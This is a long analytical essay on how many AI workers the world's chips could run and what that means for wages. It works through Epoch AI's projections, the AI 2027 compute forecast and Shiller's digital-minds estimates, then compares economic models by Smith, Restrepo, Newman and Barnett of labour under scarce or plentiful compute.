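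Training and deployment depend on different parts of the supply chain. Chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly, so they work best at one site or a few closely linked ones, each with a very large power supply. Separate AI agents can run in many smaller data centres, wherever grid connections are available. Slow grid connections are therefore a greater obstacle to training, while a worldwide shortage of memory is a greater obstacle to deployment.

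## Projections of how many AI workers could run

Epoch AI's projection of AI labour covers the two leading laboratories, the one for the scenario AI 2027 covers a single imagined company, and Derek Shiller's covers AI systems with goals and personalities. Their totals can't be compared until they are converted to a common unit.

### How long two laboratories can outgrow the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic can add computing power faster than the world as a whole only while other users have chips to give up. In Epoch AI's illustration of fourfold growth against threefold, their combined share of the world's compute starts at 20% and rises by a third each year:

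20% × (4/3)^5 = 84%

After about five years, their growth would depend on total chip production.

The two laboratories' share would pass 80% sooner if the industry grew more slowly. If quarterly sales stay on Epoch AI's 2.5-fold trend, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The laboratories' share would then rise 1.6-fold a year and pass that level in three years instead of five.

It is uncertain whether they can keep quadrupling. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold, and its computing power perhaps 3.3-fold. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, although some of the 2026 increase paid for higher rents.

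Other laboratories want the same chips. The five largest laboratories had about 38% of the operational stock at the end of 2025, and if all five quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, their share would reach 80% in about two and a half years. Much of the rest is committed under long-term contracts, so a laboratory may have to buy out the current user, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1.

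At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents. With 44% of them used for inference and 15 workers per inference chip, the two companies could run about 19 million worker-equivalents. If their chip capacity grew fourfold each year, they could run 1.2 billion by the end of 2028, even if the models became no more efficient. That would take about 190 million H100-equivalents, roughly 70% of all the chips that would be running if the total kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

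Continuing to quadruple after that would require spending to triple annually, because chips become only about 30% more cost-effective each year. Starting from Epoch AI's rough figure of $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $9.5 trillion in 2029, or around 8% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically. Even without such growth, it doesn't expect progress to stop, because steady spending would still enlarge the stock for years and companies can train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

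### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, in which a leading company's AI systems take over its research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated that by the end of 2027 the company could use only 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

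Dean assumed that chips would improve 1.35-fold a year and that production, limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory, would grow 1.65-fold, for combined growth of about 2.25-fold a year. He also expected the largest two or three AI companies to increase their shares of the world's compute from 5–10% each to 15–20%.

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World chip stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold |
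| World chip stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | 53 million sold, on the 2.5-fold trend |
| World chip stock, end of 2027 | 100 million | 136 million sold, on the same trend |
| Leading company, end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.74 million (OpenAI) |
| AI data-centre spending in 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |
| Power for all AI chips, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | 24–30 gigawatts |

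The hardware is slightly ahead of Dean's forecast. On the 2.5-fold trend, companies had bought about 42 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, more than he expected by the end of the year. His forecast for the leading company also looks reasonable. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts in 2027 and continues to get about a third more computing from each gigawatt every year, it will have nearly 20 million H100-equivalents, at the top of his range of 15 to 20 million.

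Power is the main exception. The chips sold by the end of 2025 need 1.6 to 2 times as much electricity as he expected, mostly because each unit of computing uses more, but partly because there are more chips. His 62 gigawatts for 2027 is therefore probably too low, so slow grid connections threaten the forecast more than they seemed to in 2025.

To estimate how many copies could run, Dean assumes that the company in the scenario has an average of 15 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2027 and assigns about a million of them to AI researchers. He doesn't assign more because the researchers also need computing power for their experiments, which take 35% of the total. Another 22% goes to generating training data, 20% to training runs, 13% to serving customers and 4% to monitoring. With this allocation, the company would sell relatively little AI labour.

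The calculation also assumes a new chip, designed by the company for inference. Each one has the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s and the memory speed of 200. Dean works through an example with 1,000 of these chips and a model of 10 trillion parameters:

- The weights fill 5 of each chip's 17.8 terabytes of memory, and after some working space about 11 terabytes remain for conversations.
- A conversation of 20,000 tokens takes 25 gigabytes, so each chip has room for 440 copies and the 1,000 chips can run 440,000.
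- Producing one token for every copy requires the chip to read 16 terabytes. At 720 terabytes a second, each copy writes 45 tokens a second.

The company could instead spread each set of weights over ten chips and run only ten copies from each set. Each copy would generate 1,350 tokens a second, but the 1,000 chips would run only 1,000 copies, and total output would fall about 15-fold.

Dean chooses a point between these extremes and assumes that the model shrinks from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters during 2027, as the AI researchers discover better algorithms. His detailed table gives 600,000 copies for the last quarter, each running at 430 tokens a second, which is about 32 times human speed if people think at 10 words a second, as he assumes. His summary gives the better-known figures of a million copies at 50 times human speed, which imply about 2.6 times as much total output.

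The figures in the table come to 22 trillion tokens a day, only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. If a day's work takes 2.7 million tokens, that is enough for about 8 million worker-equivalents, or 8 per H100-equivalent. The estimate for GPT-5 was 15 per H100-equivalent, so Dean does not assume that the chips will be unusually productive. His figure is lower because his AI copies use a larger model and run faster.

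The scenario's bold assumption is that each copy is a better researcher than any human. If so, the number of worker-equivalents would greatly understate what the copies could achieve. Their speed would widen the gap, because a copy that thinks 32 times as fast can finish a long chain of reasoning that slower workers could not divide among themselves.

AI development has moved more slowly than in the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. At 65%, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* later raised the estimate to 70–90%. The world's chip stock has kept up with the forecast, so a global chip shortage is unlikely to explain the lag.

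### Shiller's two ways of counting digital minds

Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates how many "digital minds" will exist between now and 2050. He counts an AI system as a digital mind, whether or not it is conscious, if it shows several of five traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in complex surroundings, learning, and general intelligence. An AI friend that remembers its user would easily qualify, but a program that drafts contracts without lasting goals or a personality might not.

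Shiller's first method starts from demand. He lists possible uses, including friends, tutors, therapists, secretaries, employees, researchers, robot pets and characters in simulated worlds. For each use, he estimates when a good enough product will appear, how many people might want it, what share of them will ever adopt it and how quickly. For robot pets, he gives even odds that a suitable product arrives around 2028 to 2032 or never arrives. He expects that 5% to 25% of pet owners might be interested and that about 20% of that group will eventually buy one.

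A computer draws values from these ranges many times to produce a spread of results for each use, and Shiller adds the results across uses. The sum of the medians is 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, while the sum of the averages is 265 million. Unlikely outcomes with enormous populations, such as the widespread use of AI employees that have minds, raise the averages. His high figure of 2.3 billion is the sum of the 97.5th percentiles. It is an extreme case because it assumes that every use is near the top of its range at once.

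The second method starts from compute. Shiller projects the world's total FLOP/s, assumes that a small share of it runs digital minds, and divides by the amount each mind needs. In his moderate scenario, chips become eight times as cost-effective within eight years and the capacity to produce them rises tenfold by 2032. Total computing power reaches 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s in 2030. If 0.01% of that runs digital minds and each needs 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, there is room for 44 million:

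6.2 × 10^23 × 0.0001 ÷ (1.4 × 10^12) = 44 million

Shiller assumes that each mind needs as much computing power as running Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model with 7 billion parameters, at 100 tokens a second. Shiller also gives results using 10^15 FLOP/s per mind, Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain.

| Method | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, sum of medians | 4.8 million | 253 million |
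| Demand, sum of 97.5th percentiles | 2.3 billion | 20 billion |
| Compute, moderate scenario, 0.01% share, 7-billion-parameter unit | 44 million | 532 million |
| Compute, optimistic scenario, 0.1% share, 7-billion-parameter unit | 508 million | 13.8 billion |
| Compute, moderate scenario, 0.01% share, brain-sized unit | 62,000 | 745,000 |
| Compute, optimistic scenario, 0.1% share, brain-sized unit | 711,000 | 19 million |

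If the small model is used as the unit, supply in the moderate scenario exceeds median demand in both years. Shiller concludes that compute is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds, and that people's interest in and comfort with them will matter more.

With the brain-sized unit, each mind needs 714 times as much computing, and supply falls far below demand. In the moderate scenario, there would be room for one digital mind for every 78 that people wanted in 2030, and one for every 340 in 2035. But the 0.01% share is only an assumption, and companies would probably use more of their chips for digital minds if customers would pay for them. A fairer test is to ask how much of the world's compute each level of demand would take:

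| Level of demand | Share needed with the 7-billion-parameter unit | Share needed with the brain-sized unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2030, median | 0.001% | 0.8% |
| 2030, average | 0.06% | 43% |
| 2030, high | 0.5% | 367% |
| 2035, median | 0.005% | 3.4% |
| 2035, average | 0.05% | 34% |
| 2035, high | 0.4% | 270% |

If each AI system needs as much compute as a brain, Shiller's conclusion therefore still holds at median demand but not at high demand, which would require more compute than exists. The percentages also assume that chips run at peak speed. At 30% utilisation, every percentage would be more than three times as large, and average demand would exceed the world's supply of compute in both years.

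On the other hand, the table's figures are based on every mind running all the time. Shiller expects an AI friend to run for about six hours a week (3.6% of the time). If every digital mind ran that little, and users spread their conversations evenly over the week, even high demand in 2030 would need only 13% of the world's compute at peak speed. An AI employee or researcher could run day and night, so this saving doesn't apply to most of the labour that the scarcity claim is about.

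Models that do skilled work today use an amount of computing power between his two units. Based on Epoch AI's range, GPT-5 would use between 10^13 and 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second, which is 7 to 43 times the small unit and 17 to 100 times less than the brain-sized one. Shiller also considers Llama 3 405B, a much larger Meta model, and puts it at 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the brain-sized unit. That figure appears to be a mistake, because his formula of two FLOP per parameter per token gives 8 × 10^13.

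His projections of total compute look cautious compared with recent growth. Compute would have to grow only 1.8- to 2.1-fold a year, depending on the numerical precision, to get from the chips running at the end of 2025 to his moderate figure for 2030. In his most conservative scenario, chip production never grows and total compute levels off at 10^23 FLOP/s around 2033. If the 2.5-fold trend continues, the chips sold will pass that level between the end of 2026 and late 2027.

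Faster growth makes a hard limit less likely, but Shiller's account of demand gives a reason to expect one for some kinds of work. Population limits the demand for AI friends and tutors, because people need only so many, but he sees no clear ceiling on how much AI research or planning could be useful. If there is useful work of this kind for any number of AI systems, the number that run will depend on compute.

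### From 120 million workers to a billion

A simple projection can start from the earlier estimate that the world's chips could support about 120 million worker-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the chip stock grows by a factor of g each year and the computing needed for a given task changes by a factor of c, the number after t years is:

120 million × (g ÷ c)^t

The table below uses three growth rates for the chip stock. For each rate, the computing used per task stays the same, rises tenfold or falls tenfold. Any change happens at a steady rate over the five years to the end of 2030 and then stops. Each cell gives the date when the number of AI workers that could run passes 1 billion, roughly the number of knowledge workers in the world, followed by the number that could run at the end of 2030.

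| Yearly growth of chip stock | Ten times less computing per task | Same computing per task | Ten times more computing per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | May 2027; 290 billion | December 2027; 29 billion | April 2029; 2.9 billion |
| Twofold | November 2027; 38 billion | January 2029; 3.8 billion | May 2032; 380 million |
| None | August 2030; 1.2 billion | Never; 120 million | Never; 12 million |

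If computing per task stays the same, running more than 1 billion AI workers would require about 133 million H100-equivalents in operation, 8.3 times the starting stock. The stock would reach that level in just under two years if it tripled each year. If chip sales instead follow their 2.5-fold growth trend and chips start running one quarter after they are sold, it would reach that level around March 2028.

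The largest totals for 2030 are not realistic. Tripling every year for five years would produce 3.9 billion H100-equivalents. If these were as efficient as a GB200, their servers would use as much electricity as the whole world does now, and shortages of memory, packaging and grid connections would slow growth long before that. The dates in the top row are more credible than the totals because two of them require threefold annual growth for less than two years.

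The bottom row is also an extreme case, because it assumes that companies buy only enough chips to replace old ones. In the last quarter of 2025, companies bought about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If spending stayed at that quarter's level and each dollar bought 30% more computing every year, the stock would grow to about 183 million by the end of 2030, ignoring retired chips. That is nine times its level at the end of 2025, and the number of worker-equivalents would pass 1 billion late in 2030. Spending would have to fall far below its late-2025 level to keep the number of worker-equivalents near 120 million.

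The computing needed for each task is the most important assumption, unless the chip stock almost stops growing. Slower growth in the chip stock, twofold instead of threefold, delays the billionth worker by 13 months if the computing per task stays the same. Going from ten times less computing per task to ten times more delays it by almost two years at threefold growth, and by four and a half years at twofold growth.

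Its direction is uncertain as well. If algorithms improve 3.2-fold a year, the rate given by Gundlach and colleagues, a fixed task would need a tenth of the computing after two years. Newer chips help too. Epoch AI's figures for agent capacity imply that the average H100-equivalent could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Users keep giving agents longer tasks, and Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Longer tasks lower the number of worker-equivalents only if the extra tokens don't produce proportionally more work.

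The computing needed for a day's work also accounts for much of the uncertainty in the starting figure, which could be anywhere from 7 million to 5 billion workers. If the true figure was 7 million, capacity would reach a billion workers in the middle of 2030 with threefold annual growth, or in early 2033 with twofold growth. If it was 5 billion, the chips could already run a billion workers before the projection began. With threefold growth, a tenfold error in the computing needed for a day's work shifts the date by about two years.

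## Economic models of scarce computing power

Even if the world had enough chips to run an AI worker for each of a billion office jobs, people might keep those jobs, because the chips' owners might earn more by using the chips for something else. Economists disagree more about what work would pay in such a world than about whether people would have it.

### Comparative advantage with two kinds of work

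Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, argues that human work can stay well paid because of comparative advantage, the principle that total output is highest when each producer does the work for which it gives up the least. An investor who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals. Compute limits AI as time limits the investor, so it can make sense to leave some work to people, who don't need compute to do it, even when AI could do it better.

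In Smith's example, a given amount of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Smith says only that the human doctor's other options are worth much less, so the $50 below is an invented figure.

| Producer | One hour of medicine | One hour of engineering | Engineering given up for each $1 of medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
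| AI | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2.00 |
| Human doctor | $200 | $50 | $0.25 |

If there is compute for only one AI system, the best plan is for the AI to do engineering while the human doctor sees patients, which produces $2,200 an hour. If they swapped jobs, they would produce $1,050, and if both saw patients, $1,200. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but it gives up $2,000 of engineering for each hour it spends with patients.

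The doctor's pay depends on what compute costs to rent. Suppose the AI's only advantage is speed, and it sees five patients an hour, at $200 each, while the doctor sees one. As long as every unit of compute can earn $2,000 an hour in engineering, its owner will charge that much for it. An appointment with the AI would then cost $400, so patients would go to the doctor, who can charge up to $200.

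### What changes when chips become plentiful

Now suppose companies install so much compute that the valuable engineering work runs out, and the best remaining use for an extra unit is worth $100 an hour. The rent for a unit falls to $100 an hour, and an AI appointment costs $20. The doctor still has a comparative advantage in medicine and can find patients, but only by charging $20 or less, so her pay has fallen by 90%.

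One of Smith's readers objected that compute might become so cheap that his argument no longer mattered. Smith replied that no amount of compute could have that effect, because more AI would make society richer, and the extra spending would raise the value of AI's best uses. He suggested that if output per person reached $10 million a year, people would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

This reply explains why people would still have something useful to do, but not how much they would be paid. The rent on chips depends on the least valuable thing chips are still used for, and that use can become less valuable even as the best uses become more valuable. In the example, the doctor can charge $200 only if the last unit of compute still earns at least $1,000 an hour.

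A lower wage in dollars does not necessarily make the doctor poorer, because prices fall too. An hour of her work used to buy a tenth of an hour of AI engineering, and now it buys a fifth. She does become poorer if she spends most of her income on things that chips don't make cheaper, such as land, energy and perhaps food. Much of the disagreement among economists is about how scarce those things will be.

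Smith himself warns that people could end up like horses if AI's owners bid up the price of energy far enough. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived because the urban land and human care they needed were worth more in other uses.

### Restrepo's model of an economy that runs on compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where such an economy ends up. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who has also sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. He assumes that compute keeps growing without limit and that the world develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. For each kind of work:

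work done = human labour + compute ÷ α

Here α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. AGI makes α finite for all work, but α can still be so large that nobody would pay for the replacement.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Work is a *bottleneck* if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it. He suggests that this kind may include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. His examples are hospitality, crafts, design and perhaps academic economics.

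In the model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. This is compatible with comparative advantage, although that principle seems to suggest that AI and people should specialise. Suppose AI did all the engineering and people did all the medicine. Engineering would grow with the number of chips, while medicine would not grow. If medicine is a bottleneck, each extra appointment would become more valuable until it was worth moving some chips into medicine. Restrepo notes that the textbook theory of trade never required both sides to specialise. A large enough country makes both goods, and its costs then set their relative price.

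Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, compute and labour add together instead of multiplying. If all work is a bottleneck, the result is:

output = A × (compute + the compute that would replace all human labour)

A is the output added by one more unit of compute, and also the rent on that unit. Suppose A is $10 a day, the economy has 700 units of compute, and each of its 100 workers could be replaced by 3 units. Output is $10 × (700 + 300) = $10,000 a day. Each worker earns $30 a day, and workers together receive 30% of income. If compute grows to 9,700 units, output rises to $100,000 a day, but each worker still earns $30 and workers' share of income falls to 3%.

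The same rule caps pay in supplementary work. People who do the supplementary work that AI does not do earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, since otherwise employers would use the compute.

Although workers' share of income shrinks, Restrepo finds that workers as a group earn more than they did before AI existed. If they did not, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The proof requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources, because such a zone would otherwise have to compete with AI for land and energy.

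In *Discussion*, a published response, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) find the benefit to workers much less certain. The economy is already partly automated, so a comparison with an economy without AI does not show whether workers will gain from now on. They also point out that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth even with AGI.

### Whether chips or algorithms set the pace

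In Restrepo's model, the transition to this end state depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If compute is the limit, AI can already do the work, but there are too few chips to use it everywhere. If the limit is algorithms, there are more than enough chips, and AI takes over each task as soon as someone works out how to automate it.

Suppose an accountant keeps books and advises clients, and that bookkeeping takes little compute while advice takes a lot. If compute is the limit, AI takes over bookkeeping gradually, and accountants' pay falls for a time as they move into advice. AI starts giving advice only when accountants' pay has reached the cost of the compute that would replace them, so their pay doesn't drop suddenly. Total wages across the economy rise throughout.

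If algorithms limit what AI can do, bookkeeping jobs disappear as soon as the software works. Accountants may then earn a large premium for advice, because only people can give it. Once AI can give that advice too, their pay immediately drops to the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. Noahpinion describes a similar result from a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages fall abruptly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last human task.

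Chip rental prices are some evidence of which transition is under way. In the model, the value of compute falls steadily if compute is the limit, and can jump if algorithms are. The composite H100 rental price in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. But the price of one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and SemiAnalysis links the rise partly to demand for coding agents. A jump after AI acquires a new ability fits the algorithm-limited case. But this evidence is weak, because more expensive memory also raised server prices and led some operators to delay or abandon new installations.

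Restrepo thinks the actual path could mix the two. Thompson and colleagues agree, but criticise him for treating the growth of compute as given, when companies will buy chips only if using them is profitable. If AI's cost per task falls slowly, they argue, the stock of compute could level off before AI replaces most labour, which is an economic argument for the growth version of the scarcity claim. They cite a 2024 study of computer vision, which found that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The price of reaching a given score on language-model benchmarks has fallen faster than that, so office work may be automated more quickly.

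### The wage ceiling at present rents

Restrepo's cap on wages can be put in dollars. If AI can do a job, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than it costs to rent the chips that would do the same work. With chips running all day, the ceiling for an eight-hour worker is:

hourly wage ceiling = 24 × hourly rent ÷ (8 × workers per chip)

An H100 cost $2.95 an hour on November 28, 2026, according to EconoTimes, or $70.80 for a full day. The brain comparison gives about one eight-hour worker per chip, at 16-bit precision and 30% utilisation, while the token estimate gives about 15. Dividing the daily cost by the hours worked puts the ceiling at $8.85 an hour on the brain comparison and $0.59 on the token estimate.

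Scarcity raises the ceiling, because it rises in proportion to rent:

| Hourly rent of an H100 | Ceiling at one worker per chip | Ceiling at 15 workers per chip |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | $5.10 | $0.34 |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $7.05 | $0.47 |
| $2.95 (November 28, 2026) | $8.85 | $0.59 |
| $6.62 (composite price, second half of 2023) | $19.86 | $1.32 |
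| $150 (hypothetical) | $450 | $30 |

These figures cover only the chips. An employer would also pay for the model developer's profit, failed attempts and people to check the results. If those costs made AI labour five times as expensive, the lower ceiling would still be about $3 an hour.

No ceiling applies to work that AI cannot do at any price. For work it can do, a ceiling based on an average hour may be too low. In Restrepo's model, people move to the tasks where they save the most compute, so a worker's ceiling depends on their hardest task, which may take AI far more tokens than the average hour.

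If one chip could do the jobs of 15 people who earn $30 an hour, it would replace $3,600 of wages a day, while renting it costs $71 a day. Employers would bid against one another for chips until the rent approached $150 an hour. If each chip could replace only one worker, the rent would approach $10 an hour. Actual rents are well below both figures, which suggests that what AI can do and how fast firms adopt it now limit replacement in most office jobs more than the number of chips does. Long contracts may delay the response of rents, but probably not enough to explain a 50-fold gap.

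Rents could also fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers in the weeks before it was published. Better algorithms affect the ceiling in the same way as lower rents, because they let each chip run more AI workers.

### Quality, coordination and the next chip factory

The blogger Steve Newman thinks comparative advantage depends on assumptions that would fail if AI were better at everything. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, he points out that many jobs use up something valuable, which a worse worker would waste. Five poor operations also can't replace the one good operation a patient needs.

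Using Smith's numbers, suppose an AI appointment is worth $1,000 because it is better, rather than faster as in the earlier example, and each patient needs only one. When AI appointments cost $2,000, patients choose the human doctor, whose appointment is worth $200. If the price falls to $900, an AI appointment leaves the patient $100 better off, so the doctor can charge no more than $100. Below $800, patients would choose the AI even if the doctor worked for free.

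Coordination costs have a similar effect. Newman expects that AI will often finish a job in less time than it takes to explain it to a person, even without counting the time needed to find someone and agree a price. If working with a person takes five extra minutes of a manager's time at $60 an hour, the job costs $5 more. That is more than eight times the cost of the chip time for an hour of work, which is $0.59 on the token estimate.

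He also doubts that people could retrain fast enough. Smith shares this worry, and imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years before people have to do the work again, by which time the medical schools would have withered.

A commenter on Newman's post replied that AI labour would be too expensive for ordinary jobs because every system would be busy with work such as fusion research or curing diseases. This reply answers the points about quality and coordination only if compute stays scarce, which Newman doubts. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024, Newman asked why an economy focused on growth would spend resources on supporting human workers when it could build more chip factories. Smith had cited Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman answered that the world could still build more factories, of an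 older type if necessary. Smith agreed, and said that whether energy can be turned into compute cheaply depends on technology.

They also agreed that people should have plenty of work if something limits the number of AI systems. But high rents give companies a reason to loosen that limit.

### Too many workers for the available capital

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by Epoch AI, argues that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy food. Matthew Barnett uses a standard formula for output, in which L is labour, K is physical capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology (not the rent of compute, as in Restrepo's model):

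output = A × L^a × K^b

hourly wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

Because *a* is less than 1, more labour means a lower wage if nothing else changes, and AI workers count as labour. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and the labour force is the world's 1 billion knowledge workers. Adding the 120 million AI workers that the chips of late 2025 could support, on the central estimate, would lower wages by about 4%. Adding 1 billion would lower them by 24%, and adding 9 billion by 60%. A shortage of chips therefore limits the fall in wages in Barnett's model too, for as long as the shortage lasts. He doubts that it will last, because the world's compute routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking.

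Barnett calls this version of the argument imprecise, because AI would also help to build capital and improve technology. If capital grows as fast as labour and *a* and *b* add up to 1, wages do not fall. They fall if production also needs something that investment cannot increase, such as land. If land accounts for a tenth of production, so that *a* and *b* add up to 0.9, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital would lower wages by 21%, and technology would have to improve by 26% to make up for it.

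Barnett thinks technology may well improve fast enough to keep wages above subsistence for many years. It cannot do so forever, because even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses about wages alone, and people could also live on dividends or welfare payments.

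Barnett and Restrepo reach different conclusions mainly because they treat land and energy differently. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if other resources are scarce, but expects AI to expand their supply. He adds that even without that expansion, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That would help landowners, but not necessarily people who live on wages alone.

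### A simulation of when chips run short

*If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a simulation to explore the question. The simulation divides office work into five levels of difficulty and assumes how many tokens AI needs to replace an hour of human labour at each level. The user chooses how fast AI's abilities, the compute supply and the demand for work will grow, and the simulation calculates the resulting jobs and wages.

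Compute does not run out in any of the post's three scenarios. In one, employment is 28% below normal by 2030, while pay for the most difficult work has risen. In another, AI does most of the work by 2040, but everyone who wants a job still has one and wages are higher. In the most extreme scenario, there are essentially no human office workers by 2034, and compute use is still well below what is available.

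The post concludes that compute will limit the replacement of human labour only if there are many extremely valuable tasks that each need an enormous amount of it. Its token figures, which the author says came mostly from "thin air and intuition", show where that could happen. The last two columns of the table below combine these figures with the $2.95 rent, the token estimate's 40 million tokens a day per chip, and 8 million inference chips, which is half the number of chips running at the end of 2025.

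| Level of work | Tokens per hour of human labour | Chip cost of replacing that hour | Eight-hour workers the chips could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 100,000 | $0.18 | 400 million |
| Standard | 1 million | $1.77 | 40 million |
| Complex | 10 million | $17.70 | 4 million |
| Expert | 100 million | $177 | 400,000 |
| Frontier | 10 billion | $17,700 | 4,000 |

Chips cost so little for routine and standard work that they would hardly affect an employer's choice between AI and people. Their cost would be the main obstacle to using AI for expert and frontier work, where people could remain cheaper even if AI were able to do the work. This protection for workers may be brief, because if algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a fixed task 3.2-fold a year, using AI for frontier work would cost as little in about four years as using it for expert work does now.

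Smith's argument depends on a condition close to the one in the post. He expects wages to stay high if AI has so much valuable work to do that its owners won't spare chips for ordinary jobs. Tasks that are cheap to run could not use that many chips on their own. A wealthy society might find enough uses for the chips in research, where thousands of agents can work on one problem, but neither Smith nor the simulation shows that it would.

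The simulation also assumes that AI can fully replace a person at any task it can do. In many jobs the tasks depend on one another, so the few that still need a person become more valuable as AI takes over the rest. The post's author acknowledges that a model that included this dependence would probably show larger wage gains and slower replacement. The simulation also leaves out physical work, where people might find other jobs if robots develop slowly.

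### Limits set by policy

Smith argues that governments can prevent AI from crowding people out. He told Newman that limiting the energy that goes to data centres would be enough, without many different rules. When he republished his essay in 2026, he presented it as a case for some legal limit on the energy and land that data centres use, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

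If data centres could buy only a fixed amount of electricity, their owners could not outbid households for the rest, however profitable AI became. This limit would be much less effective at restricting the number of AI workers. OpenAI's computing power per gigawatt has been rising by about a third a year, and better algorithms have been reducing the compute needed for a fixed task about 3.2-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the same electricity support ten times as many AI workers in under two years. A government that wanted to keep AI labour scarce would have to keep tightening the limit or restrict chips.

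Restrepo's model gives a reason not to limit data centres. Scarce compute raises the ceiling on wages, but during a transition limited by compute, total wages rise as compute grows, because more AI in one part of the economy makes human work in other parts more valuable. If compute and labour are the only scarce resources, a cap on compute would lower workers' total income and slow the growth of output. The case for limiting data centres therefore depends on how much people and AI compete for energy and land.

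Governments could also let AI grow while sharing the proceeds with the public. Smith suggests nationalising natural resources and paying the income to the public, as Alaska does with its oil fund. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing the income from it. Newman and Smith agreed that people might then have no conventional jobs but would not need them.
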